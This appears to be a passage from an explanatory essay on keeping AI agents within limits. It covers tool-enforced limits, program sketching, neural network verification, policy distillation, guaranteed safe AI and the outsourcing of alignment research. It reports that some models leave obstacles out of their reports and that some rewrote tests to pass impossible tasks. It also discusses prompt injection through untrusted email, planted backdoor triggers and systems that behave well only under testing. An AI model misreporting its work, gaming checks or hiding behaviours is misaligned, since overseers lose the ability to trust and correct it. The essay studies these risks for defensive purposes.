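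The invoice program avoids that trade-off for the limits its code enforces. The model can't override the check `amount > 500`, however many times it tries. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes a broader case for enforcing limits outside the model. Models mix instructions and data in the same text, and the paper conjectures that determined attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate the two.

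Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to OpenAI's safety document, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), when reporting on their work the new models more often leave out obstacles they met. OpenAI says it is investigating why. It has also built a central system, Control Room, that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them. Obstacles are easier to track when an agent follows a fixed plan, because the program can log every failed check and retry without relying on the agent's own account.

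### When nobody can foresee the steps

Fixed plans suit invoices because every invoice needs the same treatment, but much of what people want from agents varies from case to case. Someone looking for the cause of a crash can't list the steps in advance, because each result determines where to look next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that agents, unlike traditional programs, "do not compute fixed tasks", and the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues found support this.

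Better planning can answer part of the objection. Foerster and colleagues first tried a basic version of their design on 60 screen tasks, and it solved 11 within three attempts. After they instructed the planner to observe the screen, verify its assumptions and write fallbacks, it solved 35. Many tasks that seem to require improvisation therefore have few enough likely paths to plan for in advance. But planning can't help with a request such as "do what my accountant's email says", because the steps themselves are in the untrusted email.

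For those tasks, an agent that reaches the end of its plan can propose a new one and wait for approval. Planning more often isn't enough by itself. Foerster and colleagues also tested a design based on Fides, which calls the planner again at every step but hides the tools' results from it. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent and solved 33% of the 60 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 42% for the single plan. With five attempts, the two solved almost the same share. A new plan helps only if the planner can see what the agent has found, but an instruction hidden in a document can then influence the plan, which leaves the person approving it as the main defence.

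It is uncertain how good a defence that is. Foerster and colleagues mention that people could inspect or approve plans before they run, but they don't measure how many mistakes a reader would catch. A reader could check the invoice program in a minute, but a plan of 213 lines, half of which won't run, would be much harder to check. The TiCoder study also gives some reason to doubt that readers would catch mistakes, because developers often misjudged AI-written code without the tool's example inputs and outputs. It may therefore help to show people what a plan would do in a particular case as well as the plan itself. Frequent requests for approval may also teach people to click "yes" without reading.

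The programmer can rely less on the owner's approval by putting the limits in the tools instead of the plan. If `pay` itself looks up the account and refuses any amount over 500, those rules apply to every plan the agent proposes, much as a shield constrains a reinforcement learner whatever policy it has learned. An owner who carelessly approves a bad plan could still pay the wrong supplier, or pay the right one several times, but could not pay a stranger or pay more than 500 at once.

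## What carries over to agents whose internals cannot be searched

A programmer can trust what SKETCH returns for four reasons. A single formula describes every filling the holes allow, and the solver has no goals that would favor one filling over another. The result is ordinary code that people can read, and the checker checks that code on every input in a stated set, such as all 32-bit words. When a trained network replaces the solver, how many of these reasons still hold depends on the network's job. The network can write the missing code once, before the program runs, or make the open choice itself on every run, as the model does when it reads an invoice.

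| Condition | Solver | Network writes the missing code | Network makes the choice on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One formula can describe every possible filling | Yes | Yes, if the holes are narrow | It can describe the possible answers, but not in practice the possible networks |
| The filler has no preference among fillings that pass | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| A person can read the completion | Yes | Yes | No |
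| The check covers a stated set of inputs | Yes | Yes, with the same checker | Only for small networks and simple properties |

Most of the losses are in the last column. When a network writes code, people can read the code, and a solver or prover can check it without any information about the network. When the network is itself the missing part, the completion consists of its weights. The largest network in the current verification competition has 138 million weights, or about 4.4 billion bits at 32 bits each, compared with 32,768 unknown bits in the tables of the AES sketch. Training tries only a tiny fraction of the possible weight settings, so a failed run doesn't show that no good setting exists, whereas a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" does show that no completion exists, within its limits.

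Narrow holes help in both cases. The bit-isolation sketch has 256 possible fillings whoever fills it, and a taxi that can only choose a direction has four options however it chooses. But the filler may still prefer some of the remaining options to others.

### Why the filler's preferences matter

Three completions of the 4-bit sketch, (0, 1), (8, 9) and (8, 1), pass the tests on inputs 0, 1 and 3, but only (0, 1) is right on all 16 inputs. If those three tests are the only check, a filler that picks at random among the three completions returns a wrong program with probability 2/3. That probability rises to 1 if the filler prefers wrong programs and falls to 0 if it prefers correct ones, perhaps because it recognises the trick.

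Real solvers don't pick at random. The solver in the earlier worked example always took the largest a and then the largest b, so it would return (8, 9) here. But that order is unrelated to which programs are wrong, so there is no reason to expect the solver to return wrong programs more often than random choice would across many sketches.

A fourth test can remove the difference between the fillers, if it is the right test:

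| Fourth test | Wrong completions left | Random filler returns a wrong one | Filler that prefers wrong ones returns one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | never | never |
| 15 | (8, 1) | 1/2 of the time | always |
| 8 to 14 | (8, 9) | 1/2 of the time | always |
| 2, 4, 5 or 6 | both | 2/3 of the time | always |

If someone draws the fourth test at random from the 13 untried inputs, the random filler returns a wrong program 51% of the time and the other filler 92% of the time. The gap grows as wrong completions become rarer, so extra tests reduce accidents long before they reduce sabotage. If one in a million passing programs is wrong, a random filler will almost never return one, while a filler that selects for wrong programs and can find one always will.

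Hiding the fourth test helps a little, because the filler has to choose a program without knowing the test. Its best choice is (8, 9), which fails only on 7 and 15, so it would fail a random hidden test 2 times in 13. With 32-bit words, the similar program would almost never fail a random test.

A sketch thus limits what an agent can output, whatever its preferences. Those preferences become irrelevant only when the check rules out every bad completion. Tests written to catch accidental bugs rarely do this, and the models that rewrote tests to pass impossible tasks show that some agents do have unwelcome preferences.

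The definition of "bad" must also cover everything the person cares about. Djinnlang requires each input to have only one acceptable output, so the model has no choice about results. But Henniger and colleagues note that a fully verified encryption program could still leak its key through the time it takes to run. The user must also trust the Dafny verifier, two programs that Dafny relies on, the translator and the unverified code that connects the program to the outside world. A filler with a motive could search any of these for a bug that a random filler would seldom find.

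### Proofs about networks

When a network has to make the choices itself, one option is to run a verifier on the network. Given a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have, the verifier, like SKETCH's checker, tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample.

A network with one input x and two neurons is enough to show the method. Each neuron applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the claim is that it never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest approach computes a range for each neuron separately. Both ranges run from 0 to 1, so this only shows that the output is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim. That bound is too high because the two neurons are never positive together. If the verifier splits the inputs at x = 0, one neuron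 is always 0 in each half, so the output is at most 1 and the claim holds.

The leading tools bound each neuron's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1, and the proof doesn't need to split the range into cases. Larger networks usually need splits as well, and each neuron that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases. No known method is quick on every network. One set of competition problems encodes SAT formulas as small networks, so verifying one of these networks requires solving its formula.

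*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The field is growing, as a comparison with the previous year shows. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track, while the 2026 results list 13 tools and 24 sets.

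The 94% is a success rate for this competition's problems, not for networks in general. Participants voted on which problems to include, and a deliberately simple tool settled 46% of them. The networks range from about 100 weights to 138 million, but only 18 problems concern the largest, which has been a benchmark since 2022. The smallest language model that Mündler and colleagues tested has about 14 times as many weights as that network. The competition includes transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The set devoted to them has two, each with two or three layers and roughly 70,000 weights, which label small pictures with about 60% accuracy. Transformers also appear in a few other sets, including a set of image generators in which only five input numbers vary.

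The properties proved are narrow too. A typical one is that a classifier gives a picture the same label when every pixel changes by a tiny amount. Proving this doesn't show that the label is right, or that the network can correctly label a different picture of the same object.

Almost a third of the main-track problems concern language, but they test a classifier with about 4,000 weights rather than a language model. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence and used a separate network to turn each version, including the original, into 30 numbers. The verifier then had to show that the classifier gives the same answer for every point in the smallest box containing all the versions. The proof doesn't cover the network that produced the numbers, and a paraphrase the researchers didn't generate could fall outside the box.

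The problems closest to overseeing an agent come from a set called cersyve. Each problem combines a controller, the system it controls and a *safety certificate*, a network that marks some states as safe. The verifier must show, throughout a bounded region, that the marked states obey the constraints and that a system that starts in a marked state stays in marked states. This is much like proving that a shield works. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights, and two to six numbers describe the system's state.

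Training a network to be easy to verify can help the method prove more, but many inputs remain unproved. One image classifier trained this way labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the pictures that the label was right and would stay right under small changes. For another 6.6%, it produced no result within 1,000 seconds. Some tools use statistical methods for larger networks, but these give only probabilistic guarantees.

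The verifiers make mistakes as well. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, recorded no wrong answers, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, a language-model agent. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof with every positive result. Other software could then check the result without trusting the tool or the person or agent that wrote it.

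### Replacing the network with a program

A network can also be used to train a program that people can read. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained a network and then fitted a decision tree to its choices. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For a toy game based on Pong, they proved that the resulting tree never loses.

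This process, called *policy distillation*, resembles completing a sketch with the network as the reference program. The permitted trees or programs are the generator, and the network's recorded choices are the tests. As with other tests, more than one program can pass them. If the network isolated bits perfectly but someone recorded its answers only for 0, 1 and 3, all three completions from the selection argument would match. Even a perfect copy would reproduce the network's mistakes, so the extracted program needs its own specification and proof. Because the proof covers only that program, the program has to replace the network in use.

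*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes two later versions of the idea. One uses automated tools to work out the algorithm inside a trained network and write it as code. The other skips the network and has an AI system write the program directly. The second has since become much more practical because coding agents can produce programs with complete proofs, as they did for Djinnlang.

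Both versions need a program that is good enough at the task and short enough to verify, and for many skills there may be no such program. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are far simpler than any policy that plays chess well. They suggest that it may often be easier to write a readable model of the environment and use it to check what an unreadable policy does than to write a readable policy.

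### Guaranteed safe AI

The *guaranteed safe AI* proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. The system can be an unreadable network, as long as its outputs pass the verifier before they take effect.

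A sketch's checker can test the bit-isolation program without a world model because the specification concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. Checking a rule against harming people requires a model of what happens after an output is used. To check a proposed drug molecule, for example, the verifier needs a model of what molecules do in the body.

The case for this effort rests on the limits of testing. Red teams, groups that try to make a system misbehave, can show that a failure exists but not that none remains. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone can also plant a behaviour in a network that is extremely hard to detect without knowing what triggers it. And a system that can detect testing could behave well only during tests. A proof that covered every input would address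 all three problems, because those inputs would include any hidden trigger.

This has been compared with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut failures to below 0.4% per decade. A written specification would also let regulators and the public see and dispute what counts as safe.

Of the three parts, the verifier shows the clearest signs of progress since 2024. AI systems were expected to take over much of the work of writing proofs, and results with Dafny suggest that this has begun for ordinary software. However, Henniger and colleagues warn that when no proof is found, the user may see the same timeout whether the specification is impossible to satisfy, the proof is hard, or the model is too weak. The main objections concern the world model and the definition of harm, which better proof-writing doesn't supply.

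### Is there a good enough model of the world?

The world may be too complicated to model well enough for a proof to be meaningful. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε (epsilon) of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, that bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Long-running agents would therefore need very accurate models or frequent checks, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, which is hard for situations that have never occurred.

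They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But such a model could exist only in the system's weights, where people might not be able to read or check it. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They would therefore have the model list everything a person might do, rather than predict what the person will do, and require the proof to cover all of it. This works for a limit such as "never pay more than 500 at once", which holds whatever the owner does. It would rarely work for "never lose the firm money", because the owner could always do something foolish.

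Their last reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down where people can challenge them. The model also lets a monitor check for signs that the assumptions have failed and switch to a simpler backup system. These are advantages over leaving the assumptions unstated, but the assumptions may still be false.

### Can anyone define harm?

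Nobody has a formal definition that would let a verifier confirm that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule against advice the system *believes* to be harmful, but checking it would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary use but fail when a capable system optimises for it, much as "the output is in order" fails as a specification for sorting.

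One of their replies is to start with tasks where the rule is easy to state. A machine that makes DNA could provably refuse to produce certain dangerous sequences, and a computer could provably refuse logins without the right credentials. A rule is also sometimes easier to state for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but a rule that a car must not hit anything needs only positions and distances. These are the strongest examples because they would be useful even if the larger programme failed. They don't help with a general-purpose assistant, whose tasks nobody knows in advance.

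For broader rules, the authors suggest having AI systems propose specifications and find cases where two candidates conflict, as TiCoder does with programs. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers those approaches, but it doesn't provide a definition of harm.

### Overseers who don't know what to ask for

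Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that people can't reliably hand over intellectual work they don't understand, including alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He starts from a comedy video in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The client doesn't know that the order makes no sense. Such a client may also hire the wrong expert or accept work that only looks right. Trial and error can't correct these failures because the client doesn't notice them.

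A formal specification would catch part of the problem. Three lines in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other, so a solver would report that the order has no solution. But an order can be consistent and still be wrong. Sketching helps people who know what they want but have forgotten how to do it, because they can still write a slow reference program, which Wentworth's client couldn't do.

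In the comments on Wentworth's post, Jonathan Paulson objected that people constantly outsource work they can't do, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. He pointed out that Tim Cook could not have designed an iPhone alone. Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually succeeds when the manager could have done any single piece of the work, or when the product is standard enough for other experts to catch mistakes. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, gave the Moon landing as a counterexample, since it was extremely hard to engineer but anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed and come home. On this view, a non-expert can outsource any achievable project by dividing it into parts whose success is just as easy to see. DirectedEvolution accepted that alignment currently has no such test.

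A later review of Wentworth's post takes a middle position, arguing that people could gain something from an AI's research if they moved slowly and had strong protection against deception, because understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer adds that nobody yet knows how to build that protection. The TiCoder study gives some support to both sides. Developers often misjudged AI-written code without the tool and did much better with its examples, but only because they knew what the right output was.

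*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is more hopeful about alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check, and proposes using it to help automate the rest. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that other sciences have similar trouble evaluating automated work, so many people will have reason to solve the problem. It also warns that mistakes in those sciences may matter less, and that their solutions may come too late. Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment before they hand it over. He expects even partial knowledge to help them notice more of the errors.

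### Safe parts, unsafe whole

If people can't judge a complicated result, they may still be able to judge its parts. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose training a highly capable model to divide hard tasks into subtasks that a human-level AI can solve and judge. The capable model would then assemble the solutions. People would regularly retrain the human-level AI to keep up with changes in human values.

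They illustrate the main risk with an agent that books a restaurant for a group. It has three functions, which ask a guest for their preferred restaurants, find one that suits everybody, and book a table. Each is harmless by itself. A good program asks every guest, finds a restaurant they all like and books it. The bad program, slightly simplified, begins like this:

```
for user in users:
    for restaurant in ask_preference(user):
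        book_table(restaurant)
```

It looks for a shared choice only after this loop finishes. If six guests each name three restaurants, it makes 18 reservations for one dinner. A judge who examined the three functions separately would find nothing wrong.

Mai and colleagues hope that a model trained on feedback about the parts will also learn to combine them well. They call this the *part-to-complete generalization* hypothesis and say it still needs testing. They suggest three ways to make it more likely to hold. The first is to restrict how the model may combine parts. A ban on loops within loops would exclude this program, though a single loop that books each guest's first choice would still make six reservations. The second is to avoid making the subtasks too simple, because simpler subtasks leave more of the logic to the combination. The third is to have the human-level AI judge a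 summary of the whole solution, which works only if the summary mentions the extra bookings.

Dalrymple and colleagues approach composition from the other direction: they would start with a requirement for the whole system and work out what each part must guarantee to meet it. For the dinner, the requirement could be that the agent makes at most one reservation. `book_table` could enforce this by refusing a second booking, just as `pay` can refuse any amount over 500. Both loops would then fail safely, although the agent might book a restaurant that most of the guests dislike.

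In an ordinary sketch, the person writes the combination and the machine fills in the parts, so the three lines above would be the programmer's own mistake. In the proposal by Mai and colleagues, the most capable model writes the combination. A separate program checks whether the final answer is correct, but nothing directly checks whether it respects people's values. A person could write the combination instead, but only for tasks they understand well enough to plan, and the proposal is meant for harder ones.
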